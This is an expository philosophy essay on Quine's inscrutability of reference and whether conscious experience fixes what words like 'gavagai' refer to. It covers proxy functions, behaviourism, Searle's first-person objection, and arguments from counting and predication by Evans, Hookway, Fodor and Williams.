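# Whether conscious experience fixes what thoughts and words refer to

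## What is in dispute and the terms needed

Inscrutability of reference is the thesis that no fact settles which of several rival assignments of referents to a speaker's words is correct. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine introduced it in 1960 with a story about translating a word that seems to mean "rabbit", and Hilary Putnam later argued for a more sweeping version. Some philosophers of mind reply that conscious experience provides such a fact. On their view, thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of anything else the word might refer to, and this difference settles what the thinker has in mind.

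### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist translating a language no outsider has ever learned, without an interpreter or a related language to help. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various scenes and notes whether the speaker assents or dissents. The linguist also has to guess which responses mean yes and no, and does so by repeating the speaker's own remarks back and seeing which response they regularly bring. Suppose the speaker assents in just those scenes where the linguist would assent to "Rabbit?". Then "Gavagai" and "Rabbit", taken as one-word sentences, match as well as observed behaviour can make them match.

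That still leaves open what "gavagai" applies to. An undetached rabbit part is a part of a rabbit, such as an ear, that is still attached to it. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa, so a speaker who applied the word to the parts would say yes and no in the same scenes as one who applied it to rabbits. The same is true of rabbit stages, which are brief temporal segments of a rabbit, such as the rabbit from noon until one second past noon. Quine added two odder candidates: the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, and rabbithood, a universal present wherever there is a rabbit.

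Pointing does not help, because a finger that points to a rabbit also points to a part of it, its present stage, a portion of the scattered object and a place where rabbithood appears. The linguist could make progress by pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. A finger that moves from the ear to the foot points to one rabbit and two different parts, and a finger that rests on a sleeping rabbit for a minute points to one rabbit and many stages. But to ask the question, the linguist must already have translated the native apparatus of individuation, the words for identity, number, plural and "another" that speakers use to mark off and count things. Quine held that the linguist could adjust those translations to suit any of the candidates. If the expression that looks like "is the same as" really means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker talking of rabbit parts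 will give the same answers as one talking of rabbits.

Quine expected any working linguist to settle on "rabbit" almost at once, and he did not advise against it. He thought the linguist takes for granted that the natives, like us, have a short word for whole rabbits and none for their stages or parts. He worried that nothing about the natives makes this assumption correct.

One natural response is that a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use. This rules out the wild candidates in the most extreme arguments for inscrutability, on which "London" might refer to any object, even the star Betelgeuse, which plays no relevant causal part in how people use the word. Quine's candidates are harder to rule out. As Williams (2007) points out in *Gavagai again*, rabbits, their stages and their undetached parts are all found in the same places, and what people say about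 rabbits typically has causal connections with all of them. A causal theory of reference alone therefore does not settle which of them "rabbit" refers to. Williams does grant Quine that stages and parts exist as objects in their own right, and that a rabbit stretches through time much as it stretches through space. Anyone who rejects those assumptions can resist the argument.

### Reference, content and supervenience

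Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing or things it is about. Content is what a thought, experience or sentence represents as being so. An expression can have content without referring to anything. Brian Loar's example is "the oldest dolphin in Andorra". Andorra is landlocked, so the phrase presumably refers to nothing, but anyone can understand what it is supposed to pick out. Two expressions can also refer to the same thing but present it in different ways, as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" do with Venus.

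The gap matters because much of the literature on experience is primarily about content and only indirectly about reference. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar accepts that causal and social relations to the outside world determine what our thoughts refer to. He holds that experience supplies their directedness, their purporting to refer. An isolated brain that was a physical duplicate of Loar's own would share the directedness but lack most of the referents. Experience could still help determine reference in the rabbit case, since a thinker's inner content may help to decide which of the many outer relations count. The surroundings might determine that a thought is about rabbits and not some lookalike species on another planet, while experience determines that it is about whole animals and not their parts. "Experience fixes reference" can therefore mean that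 experience does so alone or together with the thinker's surroundings, and the second claim is easier to defend.

Quine's thesis of the inscrutability of reference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains, concerns rival translations that assign different referents to the parts of a sentence but agree on what the whole sentence conveys, as with "There's a rabbit" and "Rabbithood is manifesting itself there". His indeterminacy of translation, in the stronger sense that he came to call a conjecture, concerns rival translations that disagree about what the whole sentence conveys.

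Quine thought he had a trivial proof of inscrutability, which uses proxy functions, one-to-one mappings of objects to objects that give every word a new referent while every sentence keeps its truth value. The mapping shows at most that the rival assignments fit the same sentences equally well. To conclude that no fact favours one of them, Quine also needed a view about what facts there are. He held that everything supervenes on the physical. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The picture on a screen, for instance, supervenes on the colours of its pixels. Nothing happens, Quine wrote, "not the flicker of a thought", without some change in the arrangement of microphysical states. If nothing physical favours rabbits over rabbit parts as the referents of "gavagai", then on this principle nothing does. He therefore concluded that there is no fact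 about which of them the word refers to, which is a stronger claim than that a linguist cannot discover the fact.

An opponent can answer that the physical facts do favour rabbits as the referent, and that Quine looked at too few of them. Those who appeal to experience usually agree with him that behaviour, brain wiring and causal history do not settle what a word refers to, but they add conscious experience, which he left out.

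### Phenomenal character and phenomenal intentionality

Phenomenal character is what it is like for a subject to be in a conscious state, such as how a toothache feels or how a ripe tomato looks. Sensory phenomenology is the phenomenal character of perception, bodily feeling, emotion, imagery and inner speech. This category is deliberately broad. It includes a sentence running silently through one's head and the faint picture of long ears that may come with the word "rabbit".

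Cognitive phenomenology is the phenomenal character that thought is said to have beyond that of the inner voice, mental pictures and moods. Its defenders hold that even without these, there is something it is like to think that rabbits have tails. Other philosophers find no such character. Even if it exists, it may be too coarse to fix what a thought refers to. For example, if every thought came with a general feeling of either understanding or confusion, that feeling would belong to thought alone, but it would not distinguish a thought about rabbits from a thought about rabbit parts.

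Phenomenal intentionality is content that a state has in virtue of its phenomenal character. ("Intentionality" is the philosophers' word for aboutness, not specifically for intending.) In a stock example, a person who has a visual experience as of a red cube thereby represents a red cube, without needing any further interpretation or causal link. Horgan and Tienson (2002), who did much to establish the idea under this name, say that phenomenology alone "constitutively" determines such content, meaning that the state has its content by virtue of the phenomenology, not merely that a law of nature links the two.

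The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) distinguishes weak, moderate and strong versions of the view that intentional states get their content from phenomenal character. On the weak version, some intentional states have their content in virtue of phenomenal character. Charles Siewert argued for this in 1998 by pointing out that visual experiences are accurate or inaccurate just as they stand. On the moderate version, which Loar holds, all intentional states either have their content in this way or get it at least partly from states that do. This version can accommodate your belief that grass is green while you are asleep, for example by treating the belief as a disposition to have conscious thoughts about grass. Such beliefs are an obvious difficulty for the strong version, held by Angela Mendelovici, on which phenomenal intentionality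 is the only kind there is. The moderate and strong versions cover only actual intentional states, so both allow for merely possible creatures whose thoughts have content from some other source.

A person can accept any of the three versions without accepting the reply about rabbits. Loar and Adam Pautz in effect confine phenomenal intentionality to perceptual and other sensory states, and Pautz thinks cognitive phenomenology has no part in fixing what we think. Someone who believes that experience is the source of all content can still deny that a special feeling distinguishes thinking about rabbits from thinking about their parts.

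### Two claims in one reply

Horgan and Tienson reply that there is plainly no indeterminacy about whether someone is thinking that rabbits have tails or that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets", because what it is like to think the one differs from what it is like to think the other. This reply treats two claims as one, though each needs its own defence.

The difference claim is that the rival thoughts differ in phenomenal character. The determination thesis is that having a certain cognitive phenomenology necessitates thinking one particular content. Pautz's 2013 chapter *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* draws a similar line between the existence of cognitive phenomenology and its power to determine content. It states the second as the claim that at least some cognitive phenomenal properties are each tied to a single content, so that nobody could have the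 property without having a conscious belief or desire with that content. On this formulation, several phenomenal characters can go with one content, but one such character cannot go with thoughts of a rabbit in one person and only with thoughts of rabbit parts in another.

If thoughts about rabbits and thoughts about rabbit parts felt exactly alike, that feel could not determine which of the two a person was thinking about, so the determination thesis would fail for this pair. The thesis could still be false if the thoughts felt different. Saul Kripke, discussing a related puzzle about what a person means by "plus", compared experiences of this sort to raw feels, which may be about nothing in particular, as a depressed mood may be. The same raw feel could reliably accompany thoughts of rabbits in one person and thoughts of rabbit parts in another.

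Another problem concerns the order of explanation. Perhaps thinking of a rabbit produces the characteristic feeling, and something else makes the thought a thought of a rabbit. The difference in feeling would then be real but would not determine what the thought is about. Brie Gertler raised this possibility in 2001 against Siewert's argument about perception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, and it applies to thought with little change. Bailey and Richards (2013) raise a further objection to Horgan, Tienson and their co-author George Graham. If phenomenology is to determine content, phenomenal states and intentional states must vary together in a certain way, and Bailey and Richards find that the existing arguments do not establish this. The determination thesis is about every possible thinker, but a person's report that two thoughts feel different is evidence only about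 that person's two thoughts.

### Systems without experience

The dispute matters for machines because, if only experience fixes reference, a system without experience has no fixed reference. The determination thesis does not establish that only experience fixes reference. It makes certain experiences sufficient for a particular content but leaves open whether anything else would suffice. The stronger conclusion requires the further claim that behaviour, internal organisation and causal history never narrow the candidates down to one by themselves. That claim is Quine's own negative result, so Graham, Horgan and Tienson need his result to hold for everything except experience.

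The conditional also leaves open whose experience counts. On the strong version of phenomenal intentionality, an existing machine without experience represents nothing. On the moderate version, such a machine might still represent something, because a state can get its content partly from phenomenal states elsewhere. Uriah Kriegel, for example, locates the relevant experiences in a possible ideal interpreter, and nothing obvious prevents that interpreter from interpreting a machine. A word can also lack a fixed reference without lacking reference altogether. A system's word "rabbit" might be indeterminate between rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts, but still not refer to trees or stars.

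Having conscious experience also does not guarantee fixed reference. In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski argues that being conscious would not by itself make a language model (a program trained to produce text) mean anything by its words. In the paper's example, someone copying hieroglyphs can be fully conscious and work with a clear purpose, but this does not guarantee that the signs express anything the copyist thinks. Defenders of the determination thesis can accept the example. They would say that the copyist lacks the relevant kind of experience, which is the experience of understanding the signs.

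## Quine's argument from proxy functions and its behaviourist premise

In the rabbit story, the linguist has to think of each rival reading separately and adjust the translation of other words to fit it. Quine later preferred a method that produces rival readings mechanically for any language, including one's own. His late-1960s essay "Ontological Relativity" applies the method to everyday objects, and by the time of his 1990 book *Pursuit of Truth*, it had become his favourite argument for inscrutability.

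### How a proxy function works

A proxy function f assigns to each object x an object f(x), called the proxy of x. Quine required the function to be one-to-one and explicit, where "explicit" means that anyone who can specify x can specify f(x). In *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Reynolds (1994) uses an example that sends London to Mount Everest, Mount Everest to the moon, the moon to London, and every other object to itself.

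The function gives all the words new referents at once. A name of x becomes a name of f(x), and a predicate that was true of certain things becomes true of their proxies and nothing else. If "is heavier than" was true of x and y in that order, it becomes true of f(x) and f(y) in that order. Every sentence keeps its spelling and grammar, and the logical words keep their meanings.

Quine's best-known choice of f maps each physical thing to its cosmic complement, everything in the physical universe except that thing. A course handout, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), applies this to "Harry is tall". On the new reading, "Harry" names the universe minus Harry, and "is tall" is true of the complements of tall things. To see that the sentence keeps its truth value, let a be the original referent of the name and F the set of things the predicate was originally true of.

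- On the old reading, the sentence is true just when a is in F.
- a is in F just when f(a) is among the proxies of the members of F.
- On the new reading, the sentence is true just when f(a) is among those proxies.

The second line holds only because f is one-to-one. If a short man shared a proxy with a tall man, "He is tall", said of the short man, would become true.

Longer sentences keep their truth values too. The truth value of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which have not changed. "Everything" now ranges over the proxies, so "Everything tall is heavy" requires every proxy of a tall thing to be a proxy of a heavy thing, which is true exactly when every tall thing is heavy. And f(x) is identical to f(y) exactly when x is identical to y, so "same", "another" and the number words can keep their usual meanings. The word "tall" has changed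 its referents along with "Harry", so nobody has to believe that the rest of the universe is tall in the ordinary sense.

A reinterpretation must preserve more than sentences' actual truth values, since speakers assent to "It's raining" on some days and not on others. In *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, Nimtz (2005) therefore allows Quine a stronger version, in which the function assigns proxies in every possible situation. The two readings then give every sentence the same truth value in every situation. For example, if Harry had been short, "Harry is tall" would have been false on both. Putnam's argument uses the same idea.

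### Why rabbit parts are a different case

A proxy function can map each rabbit to its one complement, but not to all of its many undetached parts. If a field contains a single rabbit, "There is exactly one rabbit here" is true. But the field contains many rabbit parts, so a translator who only replaces "rabbit" with "undetached rabbit part" makes the sentence false. The translator must also reinterpret the apparatus of individuation, as Quine's linguist could.

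In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) thought that further changes elsewhere in the translation could "doubtless" accommodate such a rereading, but he did not work them out for any actual language. He explained that this would mean redoing the whole translation.

There is a short proof that a new reading based on a proxy function fits, whereas Quine only expected that a reading in terms of rabbit parts would fit. Critics have challenged that expectation, most strongly with evidence from counting and identity. As Nimtz observes, their objections do not apply to proxy functions, which helps explain why Quine all but dropped his earlier argument from rabbit parts.

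The rabbit's complement, which the proof uses, is a less plausible referent than a rabbit's ear, because the ear is at least in front of the speaker, while the complement is everything the speaker is not pointing at. But a proxy function can also stay close to the rabbit. One such function swaps each rabbit with a single chosen part of it, say the whole animal except its tail, and leaves everything else alone. This function is one-to-one, so "same" and "another" keep their usual interpretations, and the new referent is where the old one was. Anyone who claims that "rabbit" determinately refers to rabbits has to exclude this interpretation, which is harder to dismiss than either the loose parts or the complement.

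### The premise about behaviour

Nimtz reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Facts about speakers' dispositions to verbal behaviour, and no other facts, determine what their words refer to.
2. For any language, these facts are compatible with indefinitely many radically different assignments of referents.
3. So indefinitely many radically different assignments are equally correct.

Proxy functions are meant to establish only the second step. The first step is the behaviourist premise, which Quine understood narrowly, in terms of a speaker's dispositions to assent to or dissent from a sentence when asked. In *Word and Object* he defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt assent to it together with those that would prompt dissent. Reynolds notes that Quine later spoke of perceptual situations instead of stimulated nerve endings, because people's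 sensory receptors differ and those differences should not interfere with translation.

The behaviourist premise also explains why Quine concluded that there is no fact about reference, rather than just that the fact is hard to find. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, points out that Quine was a realist about the hidden parts of nature, and held that a clear hypothesis about them is true or false whether or not any observation could decide it. But for Quine, to say that a foreigner's word refers to rabbits is only to propose translating it as "rabbit", as part of a scheme that fits the foreigner's behaviour. If another scheme fits equally well, then on his view no further fact makes one of them right.

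Quine's main reason for the premise was the way people learn to talk. Children observe what others say, try it themselves, and are encouraged or corrected. Someone whose usage passes wherever other people can check it counts as a master of the language, whatever happens in private between the checks. *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics* (Decock 2010) quotes a passage of *Pursuit of Truth* in which Quine deliberately contrasts the two fields, writing that one may or may not be a behaviourist in psychology, but "in linguistics one has no choice". Verhaegh finds that Quine's attitude to behaviourism in psychology was much more qualified and that he fully accepted none of the usual versions.

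The premise seemed less odd in 1960 than it does now. Decock traces it mainly to Leonard Bloomfield, the leading American linguist of the previous generation, and his successors, who wanted to classify sounds and words without appealing to meaning. Noam Chomsky's attack on behaviourist accounts of language had appeared only the year before *Word and Object*.

The facts about learning support something weaker than Quine's premise. Cheng (2018), in *Quine's Naturalism and Behaviorisms*, separates the view that observable behaviour is our only evidence for a theory of meaning from the view that such a theory may refer only to observable behaviour. A physicist who infers from a vapour trail in a cloud chamber that a proton has passed relies on observable evidence, but the theory is about something unobservable. Similarly, a theory of meaning could explain observable behaviour by the speaker's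 thoughts or intentions. Quine needs the stronger claim, but Cheng argues that Quine's naturalism, on which philosophy is continuous with natural science, supports only the claim about evidence.

Quine's behaviourist premise does not follow from physicalism alone. Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority* presents Quine's behaviourism as the form that his physicalism takes in the study of translation. But brain states are physical too, and a passage in *Word and Object* shows that Quine was prepared to disregard them. He imagines someone objecting that a bilingual must know the uniquely right translation, since a sentence and its translation correspond to one neural condition in that person's head. Quine grants the neural condition, but replies that a second bilingual could pair the sentences differently and still have the same speech dispositions within each language, differing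 only in how they translate. The two people then differ physically, but Quine still denies that the difference makes either translation the right one, and a physicalist could disagree with him about this.

The notion of behaviour in the premise is also open to question. George asks what Quine means by "assent". It cannot be inner agreement, because Quine requires the evidence to be public. Quine once suggested identifying it with the activation of certain muscle fibres, but people ordinarily learn what others are telling them without seeing any muscle fibres. George concludes that Quine cannot say what the public checkpoints are, which is a problem even for readers who do not object to behaviourism.

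### Whether behaviour already excludes the complements

Someone can accept the first step and still reject the second. Nimtz argues that a committed behaviourist can rule out most proxy functions. Speakers shout "A tiger!" in some scenes and not in others, while their willingness to say "Tigers are carnivores" does not depend on the scene. Nimtz infers that whatever "tiger" refers to must turn up in the same scenes as tigers, which a tiger's complement never does. Speakers also react to particular regions of a scene, so someone with a tiger approaching from behind is unlikely to assent to "A tiger?". The referent must therefore be where the tiger is. Nimtz adds that it should be the same sort of thing each time, since nothing in a learner's training would lead them to apply the word to a whisker one time and the tip of a nose another.

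Quine could reply that, after reinterpretation, the sight of a tiger still prompts "A tiger!" and the sentence is still true in exactly the same scenes. To exclude the complement, Nimtz also needs the principle that a word's referents are found in the region that prompts people to use it. That principle is reasonable and similar to a causal theory of reference, but a behaviourist who matches only whole sentences to scenes need not adopt it. It would also not exclude some rival referents. Nimtz allows that the region a tiger occupies also contains the tiger's surface and centre of gravity, and the rabbit without its tail would not be excluded for the same reason.

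Another objection appeals to the evidence that Quine himself admits. Under the function that sends London to Mount Everest, the new reading translates "London is foggy" as something like "Mount Everest is the proxy of a foggy place". Reynolds imagines someone receiving strong but misleading evidence that Mount Everest does not exist. That person would still assent to "London is foggy" but not to the translation. Different stimulations therefore prompt assent to the two sentences, so by Quine's own standard they are not equally good translations. Defining the function so that the two sentences have the same truth value in every possible world does not help, because a person who stopped believing in Mount Everest would also stop believing that the truth values match.

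Reynolds tries several repairs on Quine's behalf. The most promising makes London its own proxy if Mount Everest turns out not to exist. Even then, the roundabout translation allows inferences that the plain sentence does not, such as that London has a proxy. Reynolds also reports a good counter-objection, that these extra inferences would appear even if the function mapped every object to itself and so left every word's referent unchanged. They seem to result from the wording. Reynolds replies that Quine's argument depends on translation, so any failure of translation blocks it. That seems right about the argument as Quine gave it. But Reynolds's reply does not identify a fact that makes "London" refer to London, and a follower of Quine could look for another way to the same conclusion.

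### Searle's objection from one's own case

The best-known objection accepts that Quine's argument is valid but rejects its conclusion. Searle's *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (2010, first published in 1987) describes Quine's theory as one with stimulations at the nerve endings and dispositions to make sounds, but no consciousness or thought in between. In a passage that Hossein Khani quotes, Searle argues that if this were all there is to meaning, there would be no difference "for me between meaning rabbit or rabbit stage". Searle says he knows that there is a difference and that he means rabbit, so the argument must have a false premise, which he takes to be the behaviourist one. His objection is a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes an assumption by deriving something absurd from it.

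Simon Blackburn had made a similar point in 1984. He granted that a physicalist outsider might find his words indeterminate, but denied that he or his fellow speakers could find any indeterminacy in them. Hans-Johann Glock later sided with Searle, arguing that the difference between one's own case and other people's is part of what we ordinarily mean by "meaning".

Quine agreed that indeterminacy follows from his behaviourism but denied that this was a reductio of it. He also held that reference is inscrutable in one's own language, and argued for this using two rival manuals for translating between English and the native language, which he called Jungle. If we translate an English sentence into Jungle with the first manual and back into English with the second, we get a perverse translation of English into English that fits everything English speakers are disposed to say.

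Hossein Khani explains why Quine could not make an exception for the speaker, as Blackburn would have liked. If my words have determinate referents for me, then presumably the native's words have determinate referents for the native. Then there is a fact about what "gavagai" refers to, and the linguist just has trouble finding it. Quine's thesis would become only a claim of epistemic underdetermination, a result Searle would welcome.

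### Defending Quine without denying the obvious

George offers a way for Quine to keep the platitude that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. If Smith speaks English exactly as Quine does, Quine still holds that Smith's word "rabbit" can correctly be taken to refer to something else, even to cabbages, while insisting that his own refers to rabbits. George argues that these two claims are consistent, although Smith could say the same about Quine. The first concerns how to pair Smith's words with Quine's, and several pairings fit. In the second, Quine is using his own language, and anyone who uses English will agree at once that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. If Quine stops using the word and asks what it referred to, he has to ask in some language, and what the words of that language refer to will seem just as obvious to him.

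This removes the paradox but leaves the speaker knowing very little about what the words refer to. Suppose that somebody's word "rabbit" referred to the complements of rabbits and that all their other words had shifted to match. That person would also say, truly, that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. They could also truly say "I mean rabbits and not rabbit stages", because "rabbit stage" would have shifted too and the two phrases would still refer to different things. Searle therefore cannot tell which reading is correct from his agreement with these sentences. He must mean that he knows something about his own thoughts beyond his willingness to say the sentences.

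Reynolds fairly points out that Quine is asking people to abandon an ordinary view of reference, so he needs premises that they already accept. If Quine answers every objection by reinterpreting the words in it, he may protect his thesis, but he gives nobody a reason to adopt it. Someone who is confident that they mean rabbits by "rabbit" is entitled to treat this as evidence against the behaviourist premise. But someone who is confident of the premise will draw the opposite conclusion, and a reductio alone cannot settle which of them is right.

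Peter Hylton defends Quine differently. For Quine, speaking a language just is having certain dispositions, and Hylton thinks this is enough to explain speakers' special authority over their own words. Hossein Khani is not satisfied with that defence. Inspired by P. F. Strawson and Ludwig Wittgenstein, he looks for an account of this authority that takes no stand on whether determinate meanings exist. If such an account works, the authority we grant speakers is not by itself evidence that their words have determinate referents. Searle would presumably answer that he was talking about knowledge, and that the authority is only a sign of it.

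### Whether dropping behaviourism is enough

If Searle and Cheng are right to reject the behaviourist premise, Quine's argument fails, but his opponents still have to identify the fact about the speaker that makes "rabbit" refer to rabbits. Adding inner states does not automatically supply that fact. For example, someone might propose that a thinker has an inner symbol that is about rabbits because rabbits regularly activate it. This applies the causal theory of reference to a symbol instead of a word, and it leaves rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts as possible referents for the same reason.

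Itay Shani argues that cognitive theories of content are in general just as vulnerable to indeterminacy as Quine's own theory. These theories reject Quine's behaviourism and are realist about mental states, holding that people have thoughts with content. But they tacitly share his assumption that perceptual input is extensional, meaning that it differentiates objects but not the aspects, or properties, that those objects manifest. Shani holds that this assumption forces the indeterminacy, and that the solution is an intensional theory of perceptual input and of content in general, which would take aspects into account as well.

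The diagnosis explains the symbol theory's difficulty. If perception registers only that something is there, a rabbit and the rabbit without its tail will be hard to tell apart, since they are in nearly the same place and move together. If perception also registers the thing's outline, the two differ, because the outline of a whole rabbit includes the tail. But the theory would still have to explain why the symbol applies to the thing that has the outline and not to a large part of it, and a follower of Quine will ask what fact settles that.

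Shani's proposal also gives less support to the appeal to experience than it may seem to. An aspect of an object can affect a perceptual system without anyone being conscious of that aspect. For example, a camera connected to a suitable program can respond to outlines, but few people would conclude that it has experiences. So a critic of Quine could accept that the input must be sensitive to aspects and still hold that unconscious processing provides all the sensitivity that reference requires.

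## Identity, counting and plurals as evidence that needs no appeal to experience

Quine's critics have tried to show that the adjustments needed to make "gavagai" refer to undetached rabbit parts fail once speakers use the word in longer sentences. If the critics are right, ordinary linguistic behaviour is enough to rule out rabbit parts, without any appeal to experience.

### Counting two rabbits

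Suppose two rabbits are sitting in a field and the speaker says "There are two gavagai." For simplicity, suppose also that a rabbit has only seven parts (two ears, four feet and a tail). If "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" and the other words keep their usual meanings, there are fourteen gavagai in the field, and the speaker is wrong. Real rabbits have far more parts, so the error would be larger. The linguist would have to suppose that the speaker miscounts every time.

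Quine's remedy is for the translator to take "is the same as" to mean "is part of the same rabbit as". "There are exactly two Fs" means that there is an F, that there is another F which is not the same as it, and that every F is the same as one or the other. An ear of one rabbit and the tail of the other are not parts of the same rabbit, and each of the twelve remaining parts belongs with one or the other, so the sentence is true. If a third rabbit enters the field, its parts belong with neither, and "exactly two" becomes false, as it should. On this reading there are always as many gavagai as rabbits.

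The remedy works because being part of the same rabbit sorts the parts into separate groups, one for each animal. Some substitutes for identity do not always do this. Williams works out a reading on which "rabbit" refers to momentary stages, and counts them by whether they are stages of the same rabbit. A hutch that holds one rabbit all Tuesday contains infinitely many stages, but they count as one. If the rabbit split in two like an amoeba, a stage from before the split would be related in this way to the later stages of both offspring, but a stage of one offspring would not be so related to a stage of the other. "There is exactly one rabbit in the hutch on Tuesday" and "There are exactly two" could then both be true, depending on how one defines "exactly one". Rabbits do not divide, so this problem does not affect Quine's own example.

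But the new reading of "same" cannot apply across the whole language, because it would make the two ears of one rabbit the same ear. Christopher Hookway noticed a similar problem with number words, which Calvo Garzon (1999) sets out in detail in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*. A translator can take the native word for "two" to mean "two animals composed of", so that "two gavagai" becomes "two animals composed of undetached rabbit parts". But the speaker uses the same word for roses, and nobody who says "two roses" is talking about two animals composed of rose parts. Hookway lets the word mean "two animals composed of" in talk about rabbits and plain "two" everywhere else. Calvo Garzon prefers to reinterpret talk about everything as talk about parts, so he adds "two plants composed of" for roses, and would need a further clause for stones and for every other sort of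 thing.

Descriptive words also need new meanings on the part reading. The ear of a two-kilo rabbit does not weigh two kilos, so "weighs two kilos" must mean something like "belongs to a rabbit that weighs two kilos". Speakers also assume that if this gavagai is the same as that one, whatever is true of one is true of the other. A rabbit's brown ear and its white foot now count as "the same gavagai", so the word "white", when speakers apply it to gavagai, must be true of both or of neither.

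### Evans and the white foot

Quine thought that only the apparatus of individuation, such as identity, plurals and counting, could show which individual things a word applies to. Gareth Evans disagreed in "Identity and Predication" (1975), arguing that simple descriptive phrases already depend on where one rabbit ends and the next begins.

Suppose a speaker who uses "White" and "Rabbit" as one-word sentences also uses "White rabbit", and assents to it only when white covers most of a single rabbit. The presence of a rabbit and something white is not enough, and neither is a large white patch that overlaps with rabbit. If several brown rabbits huddled together so that their white tails formed one continuous patch, the speaker would still say no. Evans concluded that the boundaries of whole rabbits matter to speakers even if their language has no number words and no word for "same".

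A defender of the part reading could look for a meaning of "white" that produces the same answers. Evans tried the obvious candidates on a brown rabbit with one white foot, which speakers do not call a white gavagai. If "white" is true of white things, as we would expect, then the foot is a white gavagai, because it is both white and an undetached rabbit part. If "white" is true only of parts of white rabbits, the foot no longer counts, but speakers can no longer call a house white. If "white" is true of parts of any white thing, speakers can call a house white, but each claw on the rabbit's foot is a white gavagai, because the foot is a white thing and the claw is part of it.

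Hookway replies that "white" can mean "part of a white animal" next to "gavagai" and plain "white" everywhere else. Calvo Garzon changes "animal" to "rabbit", because on Hookway's wording speakers should also assent to "White gavagai" in front of a white cat. Evans also gives the example of a rabbit that is partly red and partly green. If "partly red gavagai" means a rabbit part that is red all over, then a partly red, partly green gavagai would be a part that is both red all over and green all over, and there are no such parts. Calvo Garzon extends Hookway's method to this case. "Partly red", said of a rabbit part, can mean that the part belongs to a rabbit with a red part. The same rabbit can also have a green part, so the contradiction disappears.

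Williams has a less piecemeal answer, though for simplicity he takes "rabbit" to refer to the point-sized parts of rabbits. He borrows it from a theory about time, which says that a momentary stage of an animal was running earlier if an earlier stage of the same animal was running. In the spatial version, a point-sized part counts as white if it and its fellow parts together have a white outer surface. The noun determines which parts are its fellows. If a black rabbit has one white ear, a point in that ear counts as white when people are talking about ears, because its fellows are the other points of the ear, but not when they are talking about rabbits. This gives the right answer about Evans's brown rabbit, with one rule for "white" instead of a list of exceptions.

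### Whether the simpler translation is the true one

Evans did not claim to have proved that every part reading fails, but he had a reason to distrust readings that succeed by adding special clauses. In a 1981 paper he imagined a language with ten names, ten predicates and therefore a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned each sentence separately. Another might know twenty-one things: what each name refers to, what each predicate is true of, and how to combine them. The two would agree about every sentence, but evidence could still distinguish them. If a stroke destroyed a speaker's grasp of one sentence but not the other ninety-nine, that would suggest the speaker had learned them separately. If the speaker also lost every other sentence containing the same name or predicate, that would suggest the speaker had built the sentences from their parts.

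Calvo Garzon applies this to "white". On Hookway's reading, a speaker needs separate pieces of knowledge to use the word for white rabbits and for white paper. Somebody who had learned it from paper and snow should therefore need further teaching to apply it to rabbits, and might lose one use while keeping the other. If speakers never learn or lose these uses separately, Hookway's reading misdescribes what they know.

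Hookway thinks Quine could dismiss this as psychology with no bearing on the physical facts. Calvo Garzon replies that the evidence could concern states of the brain, which a physicalist has to take seriously. I think this reply is correct on Quine's own terms. Calvo Garzon leaves open what the evidence would show. Williams's reading is less exposed to the objection because its rule for "white" is the same for all nouns, but it still requires each noun to come with its own way of grouping parts.

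Crispin Wright tries to draw a stronger conclusion from simplicity. In physics, the more complicated of two theories may be the true one, because the simpler one may misdescribe the world. Quine denies that there are hidden facts about meaning. Wright infers that a translation only has to fit speakers' behaviour, so the simplest one that does is true by default. Calvo Garzon objects that anyone who preferred a more complicated translation would then be making a real mistake. By Wright's own standards, that is a sign that there are substantial facts about meaning, which the argument began by denying. Even if Wright could answer this, "rabbit" would refer to rabbits only because that gives the simplest translation, whereas Searle thought he knew something more than that about what he meant.

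### Fodor on rabbits and ears

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, held that a mental symbol gets its content from causal or lawlike relations to things outside the head. Such relations do not distinguish rabbits from their undetached parts, so in *The Elm and the Expert* he added a test based on the inferences a thinker is willing to make.

Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, explain the test with the phrase "front half of a rabbit". No rabbit is the front half of a rabbit, so if the speaker's words mean what they seem to, the speaker will never accept "A is a rabbit and a front half of a rabbit", whatever A may be. But if the words really mean "rabbit part" and "part of the front half of a rabbit", a speaker who is asked about a rabbit's nose should accept the sentence, because the nose is both. The test relies only on which sentences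 speakers accept, not on what they have in mind or how it feels.

Williams uses a shorter sentence that nobody accepts, "There is something that is both a rabbit and an ear." If "rabbit" applied to undetached parts of rabbits, it would apply to ears, and it is hard to see how "ear" could then fail to apply to some of the same things, which would make the sentence true. Reinterpreting "and" is not an attractive reply for Quine, because he held that linguists could agree about the logical words and would disagree only about the rest.

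The best reply Williams can find makes nouns depend on context in the same way as "white". A point in the ear counts as a rabbit only if it and the points grouped with it in that context make up a rabbit. When people are talking about ears, those points make up an ear, so it does not count. The odd sentence is then false unless the context changes between "rabbit" and "ear". But contexts do sometimes change in the middle of a sentence, and the theory about time on which Williams models his account depends on such changes. Suppose a sculptor made a statue 35 years ago from a lump of clay that is millions of years old, and the statue and the clay are now the same momentary object. We want to say that the statue is 35 years old and the clay is millions of years old, which requires the context to change halfway through. Williams sees no principled way to allow the change there and forbid it in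 the sentence about the rabbit and the ear.

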